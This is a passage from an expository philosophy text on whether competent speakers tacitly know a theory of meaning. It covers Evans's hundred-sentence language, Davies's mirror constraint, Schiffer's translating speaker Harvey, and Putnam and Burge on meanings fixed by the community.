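Quine doubted that evidence could show which procedure a speaker has. In a 1972 paper, he imagined two schools in Denmark. One teaches its boys English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and in the end all the boys sound alike. Quine concluded that both grammars *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, but each *guides* only those who learned it.

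The difference is easy to find with the schoolboys, because they memorised their rules and could presumably recite them. Native speakers memorised no such rules, and Johnson and Lepore explain why this matters. Any theory with finitely many axioms has infinitely many other finite sets of axioms that yield the same theorems, so if English has one finite grammar, it has infinitely many, all of which fit. Quine allowed us to say that one of them guides an ordinary speaker only if it has some connection with her dispositions to observable behaviour. But the grammars agree about every sentence, so it is hard to see what that connection could be.

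Johnson and Lepore find two challenges in Quine's text. The first is to explain how there *could* be evidence for one grammar over its equivalents. A far-fetched story is enough to meet it, such as one about a possible world where people write out their grammars under hypnosis. The second is to say whether there actually is such evidence, which no story can settle. They think Quine meant the second.

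Jerry Fodor had already suggested a way to find a speaker's rules in 1968. He argued that if the best simulation of an organism's behavior is a machine that follows certain instructions, then the organism tacitly knows those instructions, because like effects have like causes. But a machine running Pietroski's upper formula would perfectly simulate one running the lower formula, so the inference would give the wrong answer. Fodor did require the simulation to be "optimal", but his inference then depends on a standard of optimality that matching outputs cannot supply.

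A defender of tacit knowledge could also retreat to the weaker claim that speakers tacitly know what each sentence means, without saying how they work it out. Johnson and Lepore find this position in Chomsky's early work. Equivalent grammars would then specify the same knowledge, so Quine's challenge would no longer apply. But she would also lose the explanation of how the villager understood "ba ba ba tok", which was the reason for positing tacit knowledge.

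### Evans's hundred sentences

Gareth Evans gave the most influential answer to the challenge in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He made up a language with ten names, *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, and ten predicates, *F*, *G*, *H* and so on. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means bald and *G* means happy.

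One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald" is an axiom, "*Ga* is true if and only if John is happy" is another, and none of them has anything to do with the rest. A compositional theory needs only 21. Ten axioms pair names with people, ten pair predicates with properties, and one covers combination. The meaning of *Fa* then takes three axioms to derive:

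- The name *a* denotes John.
- An object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

Together these entail that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald, as the list also states. The two theories agree about all 100 sentences and so generate the same L. The difference in the number of axioms grows with the vocabulary. For a thousand names and a thousand predicates, a list would need a million axioms and a compositional theory 2,001. But Evans's language is small enough that someone could learn the list by heart, which makes it a good test of whether one theory can be true of a speaker when its equivalent is false.

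Evans proposed that tacitly knowing an axiom is having a certain disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if she is disposed, on hearing *a* joined to any predicate that she tacitly knows to stand for a particular property, to judge the sentence true if and only if John has that property. Likewise, she tacitly knows that *F* means bald if she is disposed, on hearing *F* joined to any name whose bearer she tacitly knows, to judge the sentence true if and only if the bearer is bald.

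A speaker who had memorised the list would make all the right judgements too, but on Evans's account she would not tacitly know the compositional theory. By a disposition he meant an underlying state that causes a speaker to respond as she does in certain circumstances, not just the fact that she would respond that way. The list theory is true of someone who has 100 such states, one for each sentence. The compositional theory is true of someone who has 20, one for each word. Two of these states jointly cause her response to any sentence, and each contributes to her responses to ten sentences.

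These speakers give the same answers as long as nothing changes, but they would learn differently. The ten sentences *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on contain all twenty words. A learner who works out each word's contribution from those ten can understand the other ninety without further teaching, while a learner who builds a list must be taught each of the ninety separately. If the language later gains an eleventh name, a compositional speaker who learns it from one example can understand ten new sentences, and a list speaker only one.

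The two speakers would also forget differently. If an illness destroys the compositional speaker's state for *a*, she loses all ten sentences about John and keeps the other ninety. She cannot lose *Fa* while she still understands *Ga* and *Fb*, because understanding those requires her states for *a* and *F*. The list speaker can lose any sentence and keep the rest. If she lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten containing some one word is about one in 870 billion.

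This meets Quine's demand for a link to observable behaviour, because learning and forgetting are observable. The two speakers share their present use of the language, but that is only part of what they are disposed to do. Evans also allowed evidence from how speakers perceive the structure of sentences, and he thought that a good account of the brain would be decisive. Wright objects to this last claim, arguing that patterns of learning and loss would themselves determine which account of the brain we accepted. He seems right, at least as long as nobody can recognise a word's meaning in brain tissue without first looking at what the person understands.

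Some such evidence is familiar. Someone who has just met a woman named Imelda can immediately understand "Imelda is bald" and "Imelda is late again", which nobody who had learned English as a list of sentences could do. It is much harder to choose among the many compositional grammars for English, and philosophers had done little work on this by 1986, when Wright pointed out that those who built such theories had relied on shared intuitions about what sentences mean, and hardly ever on data about how language is acquired or lost.

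### Davies on causal structure

Martin Davies tightened Evans's account in the 1980s. On his version, tacit knowledge of a theory is a causal structure in the speaker that mirrors the structure of the theory's derivations. Wherever the theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state must figure in the causal explanation of how the speaker understands each of them. Davies calls this the mirror constraint. His account identifies tacit knowledge with whatever underlies the speaker's dispositions, not with the dispositions themselves.

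He also found a case in which patterns of loss would mislead, described in the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020). A speaker's memory stores the list in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, with one sentence in each cell. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient to survive, one supplied along its row and the other along its column. A blockage in the row for *a* would therefore destroy her memory of exactly the ten sentences about John. She would lose sentences in the same pattern as a compositional speaker, although her memory contains only a list.

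Davies's diagnosis was that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells. The pipes would supply the cells in the same way if they held telephone numbers. To exclude such cases, he looked at how speakers revise meanings. Suppose our speaker learns that she has misunderstood *Fa*, which really means that John is clean-shaven. If she has a single state for the word *F*, correcting it changes how she understands all ten sentences containing *F*, so she will now take *Fb* to mean that Harry is clean-shaven. If she instead stores the meanings in a hundred separate cells, the correction changes only one cell, however the nutrients reach it.

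How a speaker revises her understanding can be evidence of which theory she tacitly knows, even when the theories treat each word alike. In a 1987 paper subtitled "can a 5 % difference matter?", Davies compares the 21-axiom theory with a 20-axiom theory. The shorter theory has no separate axiom for combination, because each predicate's axiom includes how to combine it with a name. Suppose a speaker discovers that plain sentences in this language are always about yesterday, so that *Fa* means that John was bald yesterday. If she has one state for combination, she can correct her understanding of every sentence with a single change. If her states match the 20-axiom theory, she has to correct each predicate separately. The table gives the number of sentences that one change would affect in each speaker.

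| Change in the speaker | List (100 axioms) | Combination built into predicates (20 axioms) | Separate rule of combination (21 axioms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or losing a name | 1 at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Revising the meaning of a predicate | 1 at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Revising how predicates combine with names | 1 at a time | 10 | 100 |

The blog post questions whether this settles the matter. If nutrients can imitate the pattern of loss, perhaps another mechanism that encodes no information could imitate the pattern of revision, and Davies has no full account of what makes a state informational rather than merely causal. But when the cell for *Fa* changed from "John is bald" to "John is clean-shaven", such a mechanism would have to change the cell for *Fb* from "Harry is bald" to "Harry is clean-shaven", and make the corresponding change for the rest of the ten names. A mechanism that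 did this reliably would be treating *F* as a unit with one meaning, and it is hard to see what more a state would need to encode the meaning of *F*.

In 1990 Davies applied the account to artificial neural networks, where no programmer has written down any rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know* (Budding 2025) names three constraints that a system must satisfy to have tacit knowledge of a rule in Davies's sense: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Evans's language illustrates each constraint.

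- Semantic description: we can describe the system's inputs and outputs by what they mean, so that its transitions follow a pattern. Each input that contains *a*, for instance, leads to a judgement about John.
- Causal systematicity: the transitions in that pattern have a common causal explanation. One mechanism is at work in all ten sentences about John, where a list would have ten mechanisms that happened to agree.
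- Syntactic structure: the inputs that share an element of meaning also share some physical feature to which the mechanism responds. If the inner states for *Fa* and *Ga* had nothing physical in common, no single mechanism could treat them alike on account of *a*.

The speaker with the hundred cells satisfies semantic description, since her judgements follow the pattern perfectly, but she fails causal systematicity. Tacit knowledge thus requires more than conforming to a rule, which takes no particular internal structure, but less than containing an explicit statement of the rule that the system could look up. Davies denied that neural networks met the constraints, but Budding argues that large language models can.

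### Whether the state concerns meaning

Wright's main objection to Evans is that none of this gives us a reason to describe the speaker with a theory about *meaning*. Someone could keep the list of 100 axioms and add notes about causes, for example that one brain state helps explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*. We could predict the same patterns of learning and loss from these notes, which need not mention John.

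According to the blog post, Alexander Miller replies that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if we require it to deliver the right meanings, whatever vocabulary it uses. That is fair, but it seems to concede that the list with notes would do equally well. A better reason to prefer the compositional theory is that the notes don't predict what a new sentence containing *a* will mean to the speaker. They predict only that she will gain or lose her understanding of such sentences together. When she hears *a* with a predicate she learned this morning, she will take the sentence to be about John. To predict that, someone would have to add to the note that the state for *a* contributes John, which would make the note equivalent to the axiom.

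Wright also noticed that the theory has 21 axioms but Evans's speaker has only 20 states. On Evans's definitions, anyone who has the right dispositions for names and predicates already combines them correctly, so no separate state corresponds to the axiom for combination. Davies's test of revision seems to answer this, because a speaker who could correct all 100 sentences in one step would have something that corresponds to that axiom. Accepting this answer also means that Evans's evidence from learning and loss was not enough to support the 21-axiom theory over its 20-axiom rival.

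Another objection is that the definitions are circular, since the one for names mentions tacit knowledge of predicates and the one for predicates mentions tacit knowledge of names. Wright grants that this matches how we ordinarily think of understanding a word, as the ability to understand sentences containing it if one understands the rest. But he wants the definition of a disposition to specify what the disposition produces, and when, without assuming the reader already knows. Defining all the dispositions at once seems to meet this demand. A speaker tacitly knows the theory if she has twenty states that jointly produce the right judgements, with each state contributing to its own ten sentences, just as two equations can together fix two unknowns that neither can fix alone.

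In his own proposal, Wright compares speakers to homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way back from an unfamiliar place, we might write a program that takes a description of what the bird can sense and produces a direction to fly. We could write it from the armchair, and further investigation would show how the bird's nervous system embodies it. We need not suppose that the pigeon *believes* the program. A theory of meaning could be a program of this kind for speakers, and its axioms need not match brain states one to one. This avoids some of the difficulties with Evans's dispositions, but as Wright admits, it depends on an account of how a system "embodies" information. If several equivalent programs would serve, we also need to know which one the speaker embodies. Davies's mirror constraint answers that question, so Wright's proposal seems to need something like it.

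### Whether the state is knowledge

Evans himself raised the best-known doubt about whether "knowledge" is the right word. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid that food, and we may casually say that it believes the food is poisonous. A person who really believes this can also warn her family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or serve the food to an enemy, whereas the rat can only avoid it. Evans thought that a belief must be able to serve many projects, depending on what else the believer believes and wants.

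By that standard, the axioms of a semantic theory are more like the rat's disposition. A speaker's state for *a* seems only to help her work out what sentences containing *a* mean. Evans held that a speaker can use such information only to speak and understand the language, and cannot combine it with her beliefs to form new ones. Wright asks what desire leads a speaker to use her axioms this way, and what she might do with them if she wanted something else, and writes that "the question draws a complete blank." He considers whether speakers might *intend* to follow the axioms, as parties to a convention would, but finds the same difficulty, because a person can try various ways of carrying out an intention, which is not true of a mere disposition.

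Knowledge of what a whole sentence means, by contrast, can serve many purposes. A lookout who knows what "mip" means can use that knowledge to inform, to deceive or to keep silent at the right moment. Evans's doubt therefore doesn't apply to Cinderella's belief about what "It's almost midnight!" means, only to the axioms from which she is supposed to derive it.

Evans accepted the consequence and kept using the term "tacit knowledge" for states that he did not regard as beliefs. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* calls this sleight of hand. It argues that the work on learning, loss and revision shows how to choose between theories but does not connect the chosen theory with the speaker's reasons, justification or concepts, and so "it isn't any form of knowledge". Thomas Nagel had hoped to find such a connection in recognition. A patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge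 a motive that he had denied, and speakers who see an accurate statement of a grammatical rule sometimes similarly feel that they knew it all along. Stephen Stich replied that most of the rules linguists propose are far too abstract and technical to produce that feeling.

Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues instead that knowledge of meaning passes Evans's test. She distinguishes tacit states, which are cut off from reasoning, from implicit knowledge, which a person can use in reasoning although she cannot put it into words. When Jane says that the dinner is ready, Sally understands her by knowing what the words mean and what follows from combining them. Waights Hickman's argument rests on the claims that a fact can be someone's reason only if she knows it, and that acting on reasons one does not know is a failure of rationality. If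 facts about meaning are among people's reasons for choosing and interpreting words as they do, then either people know those facts or their use of language is systematically irrational.

This is more convincing for the meanings of words than for the rule of combination. Speakers plainly reason with word meanings when they make puns, pick a vague word to avoid an awkward admission, or object that a headline misuses "livid". Wright could reply that in these cases the knowledge has become explicit, and he allows that explicit knowledge of an axiom would serve many purposes. The rule of combination is harder for Waights Hickman, since few people use it for anything except understanding sentences. She accepts limits on how far implicit knowledge can mix with a person's other beliefs, and she claims nothing about the order of causes in the brain. Someone could therefore accept her thesis without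 accepting that speakers have tacit grasp, or the reverse.

Tacit grasp survives these objections, whether or not it deserves to be called knowledge, but it is doubtful that competence requires it. In Evans's language, the speaker who memorised the list understands every sentence. Her states also mirror a grammar, but one with no entries for words, so competence in that language does not require a state for each word. Nobody can memorise English that way, and a person with a finite brain must have something more compact. In human beings this may well always be a set of states that encode the meanings of words, just as scurvy always results from a lack of vitamin C. Lewis's point about analysis would still apply, and the American philosopher Stephen Schiffer has described an imaginary speaker who, he argues, understands new sentences without any such states.

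## The view that understanding needs no internal account of meanings

In *Remnants of Meaning* (1987), Schiffer describes a hypothetical speaker named Harvey. Harvey understands English, including sentences he has never heard, although nothing in his head states what any English word or sentence means. He has only a procedure for replacing strings of symbols with other strings. Schiffer used him to test the argument that understanding new sentences requires a stored theory of word meanings.

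### From heard sentences to beliefs

Harvey thinks in Mentalese, an inner language of the kind Jerry Fodor proposed. On Fodor's hypothesis, a person who believes that snow is falling has a sentence with that meaning in her brain, and it guides her reasoning and action. Philosophers say that this sentence is in her "belief box" and that sentences for what she wants are in her "desire box". The boxes are labels for what the sentences do and need not be places in the brain.

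Dale (1996), in *The Theory of Meaning*, sets out the procedure with two speakers, Eleanor and Simon. Eleanor wants to tell Simon that Wittgenstein is clever, so her desire box contains an inner sentence meaning "I tell Simon that Wittgenstein is clever". A mechanism scans the box for sentences beginning with "I tell" and finds this one. It detaches the part after "that" and converts it into English using rules that concern only the form of sentences. Eleanor says the result aloud. The process runs roughly in reverse in Simon. He forms an inner representation of the English words he hears, and a mechanism converts it into an inner sentence meaning that Wittgenstein is clever. The mechanism then adds "Eleanor said that" to the front, and the whole sentence goes into Simon's belief box.

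The same procedure would work for the villager who heard "ba ba ba tok". Let his inner sentences be FALLING and FREEZING, with NOT as the inner sign for denial. He needs three instructions:

- For "mip", write FALLING.
- For "tok", write FREEZING.
- For "ba" followed by a sentence, write NOT followed by whatever these instructions give for that sentence.

"Ba ba ba tok" comes out as NOT NOT NOT FREEZING. He cancels two of the NOTs by ordinary reasoning and, if he trusts the lookout, concludes that it isn't freezing on the pass, which leaves only mild rain. The instructions cover infinitely many sentences but don't contain the information that "tok" has anything to do with frost. *Conditions on Understanding Language* quotes Schiffer, who called such a procedure a "translation manual" that "assigns no semantic values to the expressions of either language".

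### Whether new sentences require a theory of meaning

English is productive, which means it has infinitely many sentences, each with its own meaning. Schiffer attacked the argument that English must therefore have a compositional semantics, a finite theory that derives the meanings of sentences from those of words, and that its speakers must somehow contain this theory.

Harvey is a counterexample to the argument's last step. What he has stored is also finite, but it consists of instructions for translating. Because he is imaginary, he shows only that the argument overlooks a possibility, not that actual speakers work this way. Schiffer himself continued to treat the question about actual speakers as open. In *Meaning and Formal Semantics in Generative Grammar*, he considers what would follow if people do have an internally represented grammar that includes a theory of meaning. He concludes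 that linguists who study meaning would so far have neglected what should be their main concern.

Fodor accepted that translation into Mentalese could explain how people process sentences, but he thought the same problem then arose for Mentalese. It too is productive, and it is systematic in that whatever makes one inner sentence mean that Mary loves Bill is closely connected with whatever makes another mean that Bill loves Mary. Fodor argued that only a compositional semantics for Mentalese could explain both facts. English would then have one as well, because a finite translation manual combined with a finite theory of Mentalese gives a finite theory of English. In the village example, we would get a grammar for L by adding to Harvey's instructions that FALLING is true in w1 and w2, that FREEZING is true in w2 and w3, and that NOT reverses the truth value of what follows it.

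Schiffer replied with what he called a compositional supervenience theory. In this theory, every inner sentence has some physical property that guarantees that having the sentence in one's belief box amounts to believing a certain thing. The theory assigns a physical property to each inner word, and it assigns to each way of combining words a function from the properties of the parts to the property of the whole. These assignments determine the physical property of every inner sentence, and therefore its meaning, but the theory contains no statement of what any sentence means. Nobody could deduce what NOT FREEZING means from "NOT FREEZING has property P" without the further premise that having a sentence with P in one's belief box suffices for believing that it isn't freezing.

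Fodor objected that it is mysterious how physical properties could guarantee meanings without being identical to them, and he proposed to identify the two. Dale answers that creatures with different physical make-ups could presumably share a belief, which counts against the identification. He adds that the deduction would still need its extra premise. Dale seems right about the logic. But systematicity is a pattern among meanings, and a theory that mentions no meanings can guarantee that the pattern holds without describing it. Someone who knew all of Schiffer's physical theory would not know from it that NOT FREEZING denies what FREEZING affirms.

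Schiffer wanted to show that English might have no compositional semantics at all. The philosopher Richard Grandy objected that a translation procedure like Harvey's can exist only if English and Mentalese both have one. This dispute matters less to the question of what speakers must grasp than it did to Schiffer. Balcarras (2023), in *Is meaning cognized?*, can grant Grandy's point, because he claims only that speakers do not represent a compositional semantics, whether or not their language has one. L has a grammar even if all its speakers are like Harvey and do not represent it, just as a cyclist's path has an equation that the cyclist need not know.

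### Inner sentences without inner interpretation

Harvey's procedure may look open to Lewis's complaint about translation into Markerese, since it only pairs "tok" with another symbol.

For Harvey, though, the inner sentence FREEZING is connected to what he sees and does. Frost on the ground normally puts it in his belief box, and once it is there he reaches for his ice spikes. The sentence must therefore have a meaning, but he doesn't need a theory of that meaning to understand it. If he did, he would need a further inner language to state the theory in, then a theory of that language, and so on.

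Harvey differs from a relay operator who passes calls between two valleys by radio. She speaks neither valley's language, but she has a manual for turning the calls of one into the calls of the other. Her manual could have the same form as Harvey's, with three instructions and no mention of weather. If a lookout calls "tok" in the rain, the operator will relay it, and she could be standing in that rain herself without noticing anything wrong. Harvey, standing there, would get NOT FREEZING from his own eyes and FREEZING from the call, and he would tell the lookout that she was mistaken.

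So lacking a represented theory is different from lacking sensitivity to meaning. Harvey has recognitional grasp of L, since he can tell true calls from false ones, and he uses "tok" to inform people, to mislead them and to plan a journey, whereas the operator merely conforms. They differ in what happens to the output of the procedure, so inspecting the instructions alone would not reveal the difference.

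### Whether the procedure mirrors a grammar

Harvey may also have tacit grasp. His three instructions match, one to one, the three entries in the natural grammar for the village language. A single state handles "ba" wherever it occurs. If he learned that "tok" meant that the wind was strong, one change to the second instruction would correct every sentence containing "tok". This is the causal pattern Davies required of someone who tacitly knows a semantic theory.

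Robert Matthews made a related objection in 2003. He argued that a mechanism that maps English sentences to inner sentences with the same meanings produces the pairing that a semantic theory specifies, and so computationally implements the speaker's knowledge of that theory. Balcarras correctly replies that many theories specify the same pairing, so the pairing alone gives no reason to credit a speaker with knowing one in particular. But this reply answers only an argument from the pairing. The way the mechanism is organised can pick out one theory from the others, as Evans and Davies showed.

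Balcarras's better reply is that the mechanism needn't be organised word by word. It could turn "Bears really do fly" into an inner sentence without having four separate states for the four words. In the village language, for example, another Harvey could find the last word of a call, write FALLING or FREEZING accordingly, count the "ba"s, and put a single NOT in front if their number is odd. He gets every call right, but he never computes the meaning of "ba tok" when interpreting "ba ba tok", and none of his steps corresponds to the rule that "ba" denies the sentence after it.

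Even so, a theorist can write a grammar that matches Harvey, with entries for "mip" and "tok" and a rule about odd and even strings of "ba". A theorist could probably do the same for any finite procedure that translates correctly, after adding what the inner sentences mean. Whether the result counts as a grammar depends on how far it departs from the familiar pattern of words and combinations. Balcarras admits that any mechanism able to translate English must be systematic and in some respects compositional. Harvey is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that understanding requires a *represented* theory of meaning, but not to the claim that it requires tacit grasp in Davies's causal sense.

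Balcarras also thinks that translation better explains how actual speakers understand sentences. A compositional semantics would assign a specific meaning to well-formed English phrases such as "and dances", "which is empty" and "snake next to him". If speakers drew on such a theory, he argues, they should be able to form beliefs about these meanings as easily as they do about the meanings of sentences, but they cannot. A defender of tacit knowledge could reply that the system produces conscious beliefs only about sentences. Balcarras answers that this adds a device for turning sentences into beliefs about their meaning, and that such a device could produce those beliefs without the tacit theory.

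This argument seems to rely too heavily on conscious belief. Evans expected the states that correspond to words to do nothing except help speakers understand sentences, so he would have predicted that speakers have no conscious beliefs about what "and dances" means.

Noam Chomsky raised a different objection to translation accounts. A competent speaker knows that "Tom chased Bill" entails "Tom followed Bill with a certain intention", and he thought translation alone couldn't explain this. Balcarras answers that the speaker knows something about chasing. A German who knows no English knows it too, so it can't depend on a semantics for English. Once the speaker has translated both sentences into thoughts, he can use this knowledge to see that the first entails the second. This answer seems sufficient for this example.

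### Soames on knowing the theorems

Schiffer had not challenged the idea that a competent speaker knows what whole sentences mean. Harvey comes to believe that someone said that it is freezing, and in Balcarras's version he also believes that "tok" *means* that it is freezing. In *Semantics and semantic competence* (1989), the American philosopher Scott Soames questioned whether competence could consist in even this sort of knowledge, arguing that knowing the theorems of a semantic theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the language.

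It is easiest to see why the knowledge is not sufficient when the theorems state truth conditions. "Snow is white" is true in English if and only if snow is white. It is equally correct that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white and 2 + 2 = 4, since the addition changes nothing. Dale uses this pair to show that truth conditions don't determine meanings, because they fit English and also an imaginary language in which the sentence has arithmetic in its meaning. Someone who knew only the longer theorem would know something true and might still badly misunderstand the sentence. (This is the coarseness that Lewis recognised in sets of worlds.)

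Someone can know what a sentence means, and not just its truth conditions, without understanding it. Mitchell Green (2009), in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, imagines a reliable source telling him that a certain mile-long sentence means that 0 is not equal to 1. He would then know what the sentence means, but would hardly be said to understand it. His more ordinary example is "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore," which most people take as advice to treat every injury seriously, though it literally means that one should ignore them all. A reader who can't hear the literal meaning may accept it on authority, and she will then know what the sentence means without understanding it.

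The case against necessity is that a speaker may lack the concepts needed to know theorems about meaning. A theorem about "tok" mentions a word and uses the concept of truth or of meaning. A small child may take the right equipment on hearing "tok" without any idea of truth, or of words as things that have meanings. If so, she can't believe the theorem and therefore can't know it. In older speakers, understanding often seems to explain knowledge of what sentences mean, whereas the theory of tacit knowledge requires the reverse. An English speaker can tell you that "Snow is white" means that snow is white because she already understands the sentence and has learned how to use quotation marks and the word "means".

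*Disquotational Knowledge* contrasts Soames with the linguist and philosopher James Higginbotham, who also thought that knowledge of this kind amounts to very little but held that understanding requires it. Whether the child is a counterexample to Higginbotham depends on how much he takes "knowing" to require. If knowing requires concepts, Soames has the stronger case. Evans's tacit states do not require concepts, so the argument does not count against them.

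### Skill and the rules it respects

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Michael Devitt argued that linguistic competence is a skill rather than knowledge of theorems. He held that a competent speaker can produce sentences that express her thoughts and recover thoughts from the sentences she hears, and that this ability is more like typing or cycling than like knowing geography. Her skill has to *respect* the rules of her language, in that the sentences she produces obey them, but Devitt saw no good reason to conclude that she represents those rules. On his view, linguists describe the rules that govern what speakers produce, and finding out how speakers produce it takes separate psychological evidence.

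Balcarras lists Devitt among the philosophers who have proposed accounts like Harvey's and among those who hold that people may think in their own natural language. If people do think this way, the translation manual is almost trivial, because the mechanism only has to take an inner name of an English sentence and produce the sentence itself, as if removing quotation marks.

Three counting machines can show what it means to respect a rule. Dale gives a short theory of ordinary numerals, by which "3652" stands for 3 × 1000 + 6 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 2, with each place worth ten times the place to its right. An old mechanical counter has four numbered wheels, with gears that move each one a step for every full turn of the wheel to its right. Another counter contains a paper tape printed with all the numerals from 0000 to 9999 in order, which advances by one numeral at each count. A computer program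 might store the number ten and read it whenever it has to carry.

All three conform to the rule of place value, and their displays agree for any count up to 9999. Nothing on the tape corresponds to the rule, and a misprint spoils only one reading. The gears do correspond to the rule, so if the gear between the last two wheels stops working, the counter is right for its first ten readings and wrong for the other 9,990. Only the program represents the rule as something it can look up, and changing the stored ten to an eight would make the machine count in eights.

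A system can therefore respect every rule without encoding any of them, as Devitt said. But his argument is against the claim that speakers resemble the program, and defenders of tacit knowledge need only claim that speakers resemble the gears. Calling competence a skill doesn't settle whether speakers resemble the gears or the tape, since both counters count well. For English, the length of the tape required is a reason to doubt that speakers resemble it.

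### Understanding a word by luck

Dean Pettit challenged the link between understanding a word and knowing what it means. On a standard view, he notes in *Understanding language* (2003), to understand an expression is to know that it means what it does. His 2002 paper gives a counterexample. A traveller in Germany with fairly good German comes across the word "Krankenschwester" and asks an elderly man on a bench what it means. "It means nurse," the man replies with an air of authority. He is right, but he is senile, knows no English, and says the same words to every tourist he meets.

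The traveller now has a true belief about what "Krankenschwester" means, but only by luck, so on most accounts of knowledge he doesn't know its meaning. Pettit points out that the traveller can still use the word properly. When a German says "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", he will take her to be saying that the nurse is nice. Pettit concludes that the traveller understands the word without knowing its meaning.

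Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett argue that the traveller does know what "Krankenschwester" means. They imagine him in a ballroom with six native speakers of German and six people who speak only English, and ask how many of the thirteen know what the word means. They think the natural answer is seven. Green agrees with Pettit that the traveller doesn't know the meaning, but argues that at first he doesn't understand the word either. He has only a disposition to use it correctly, which a random generator of definitions could also have given him. Somebody who wins an unfamiliar gadget in a raffle and guesses that it belongs on his bicycle's power meter may also be disposed to use it correctly, but in Green's view this isn't enough for understanding how to use it. After a few conversations in which taking the word to mean "nurse" makes sense of what people say, the traveller will understand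 it, but by then he will also have good evidence of its meaning.

The ordinary word "understand" may not be precise enough to settle this. Something seems to be missing in the traveller's case. If a stranger tells him that the nurse is coming, he will correctly believe it, but his belief will depend on the old man's lucky reply. Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, judges accounts of understanding partly by how well they explain how people gain knowledge from what others tell them, and the traveller's grasp of the word would do poorly by that standard. But he can use the word properly as soon as he leaves the bench, which is all that competence requires. Pettit's example gives good reason to think that competence doesn't require a *justified* belief about meaning.

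Pettit's example of the traveller gives no reason to think that someone can be competent without any internal pairing of words with meanings, because the traveller has paired "Krankenschwester" with "nurse". Pettit's other example comes closer to giving one. Lightning strikes an American in a square in Munich and happens to alter her brain so that the German spoken around her becomes intelligible to her. Green replies that what she seems to hear, such as worried remarks about her condition, makes sense, and that this is already evidence that she is interpreting it correctly. But suppose she is certain that lightning can't teach anybody German, and dismisses the impression as a symptom. She would then not believe that the words mean what they seem to mean, but she would still hear a warning as a warning, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Understanding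 would in that case be more like perceiving than believing. Her altered brain might still contain states that mirror a grammar of German, and the example leaves open whether it would have to.

Whether the meaning supplied by the lightning or the old man is correct does not depend on the person who now uses the word. "Nurse" is the correct entry for "Krankenschwester" because German speakers use the word for nurses. If they had used it for midwives, the same conversation would have left the traveller just as confident, but with the wrong meaning.

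## The view that the community fixes meanings its members grasp only in part

The traveller who learned "Krankenschwester" from the old man depends on other German speakers for what his word means. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that most people depend on others in the same way for many words of their mother tongue. On this view, a speaker who only partly knows a word's meaning can still use it with the meaning the rest of the community gives it. Philosophers call this dependence on others deference.

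### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam reported that he could not tell an elm from a beech. What he knew about elms, for instance that they are deciduous trees, was equally true of beeches. Yet his word "elm" seems to have applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a way to check this. If a speaker like Putnam points at an elm and says, "This is a beech," we take him to have said something false, and it could not be false unless his word "beech" excluded that tree.

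Putnam explained this by a "division of linguistic labor". A few people can tell elms from beeches, and everyone else uses "elm" and "beech" for whatever those experts apply them to.

Sometimes there are no experts. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. In the eighteenth century nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H₂O. Putnam held that "water" still applied to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been using the word for.

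Tyler Burge described a speaker whose idea of a word is mistaken, not just incomplete. Jackman (1999) calls him Bert in *Convention and Language*. Bert tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only the joints, and Bert gives up his belief. If "arthritis" had meant whatever fitted Bert's idea of it, the word would have covered a wider group of ailments, including some in the thigh, which Jackman labels "tharthritis". Bert's belief would then have been true, and he would have had no reason to give it up.

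Burge also imagined Bert living the same life in a community that used "arthritis" for tharthritis. There, his complaint would have been correct, and it would not have been about arthritis. Only other people's use of the word differs between the two stories, so their use must help fix what Bert's word means, and even what he believes.

Bert and the doctor would both say that she corrected him. This is a problem for the objection that Bert speaks a private language in which his complaint was true all along, because in that case the doctor only mentioned that she uses the word differently.

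The village can have experts too. Suppose it adds to L the sentences "sut", which is true when hail is falling on the pass, and "gan", which is true when graupel (small, soft pellets of snow) is falling there. Only a few old lookouts can tell hail from graupel. A young villager who hears "sut" under a clear sky knows that the call is false, but he would not notice the mistake if graupel were falling. His recognitional grasp of L is therefore partial, although "sut" has as definite a meaning when he says it as when an old lookout does. If he reports "sut" when graupel is falling, he says something false that he could not himself have identified as false.

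### Functions too large for one head

The linguist Barbara Partee raised a corresponding problem for formal semantics, the study of meaning that grew out of work by Lewis and the logician Richard Montague. Montague treated semantics as a branch of mathematics and had little interest in speakers' minds. Partee wanted to combine his approach with Chomsky's, and her 1979 paper "Semantics – Mathematics or Psychology?" argued that the functions formal semantics assigns as meanings cannot be wholly in the head.

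In such a theory, the meaning of "elm" is a function that takes each possible world and returns the set of elms in it. A finite brain cannot store this function as a table, because there are infinitely many worlds, but it can store a finite rule that generates an infinite function, such as the villager's rule for "ba". Rules for combining words could be in the head in this way. But a rule for "elm" would have to separate elms from all other trees in any possible world, and Putnam had no rule that did this even for the trees around him.

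On this view, no single speaker needs to have all of L, or all of any grammar for L, in his head. The idea of tacit grasp may still hold in a modified form. Putnam may well have had the single state for "elm" that Davies required, but whether that state stood for elms or for beeches would then depend partly on the people he got the word from. A speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth could have exactly the same internal structure and tacitly know different axioms about "water".

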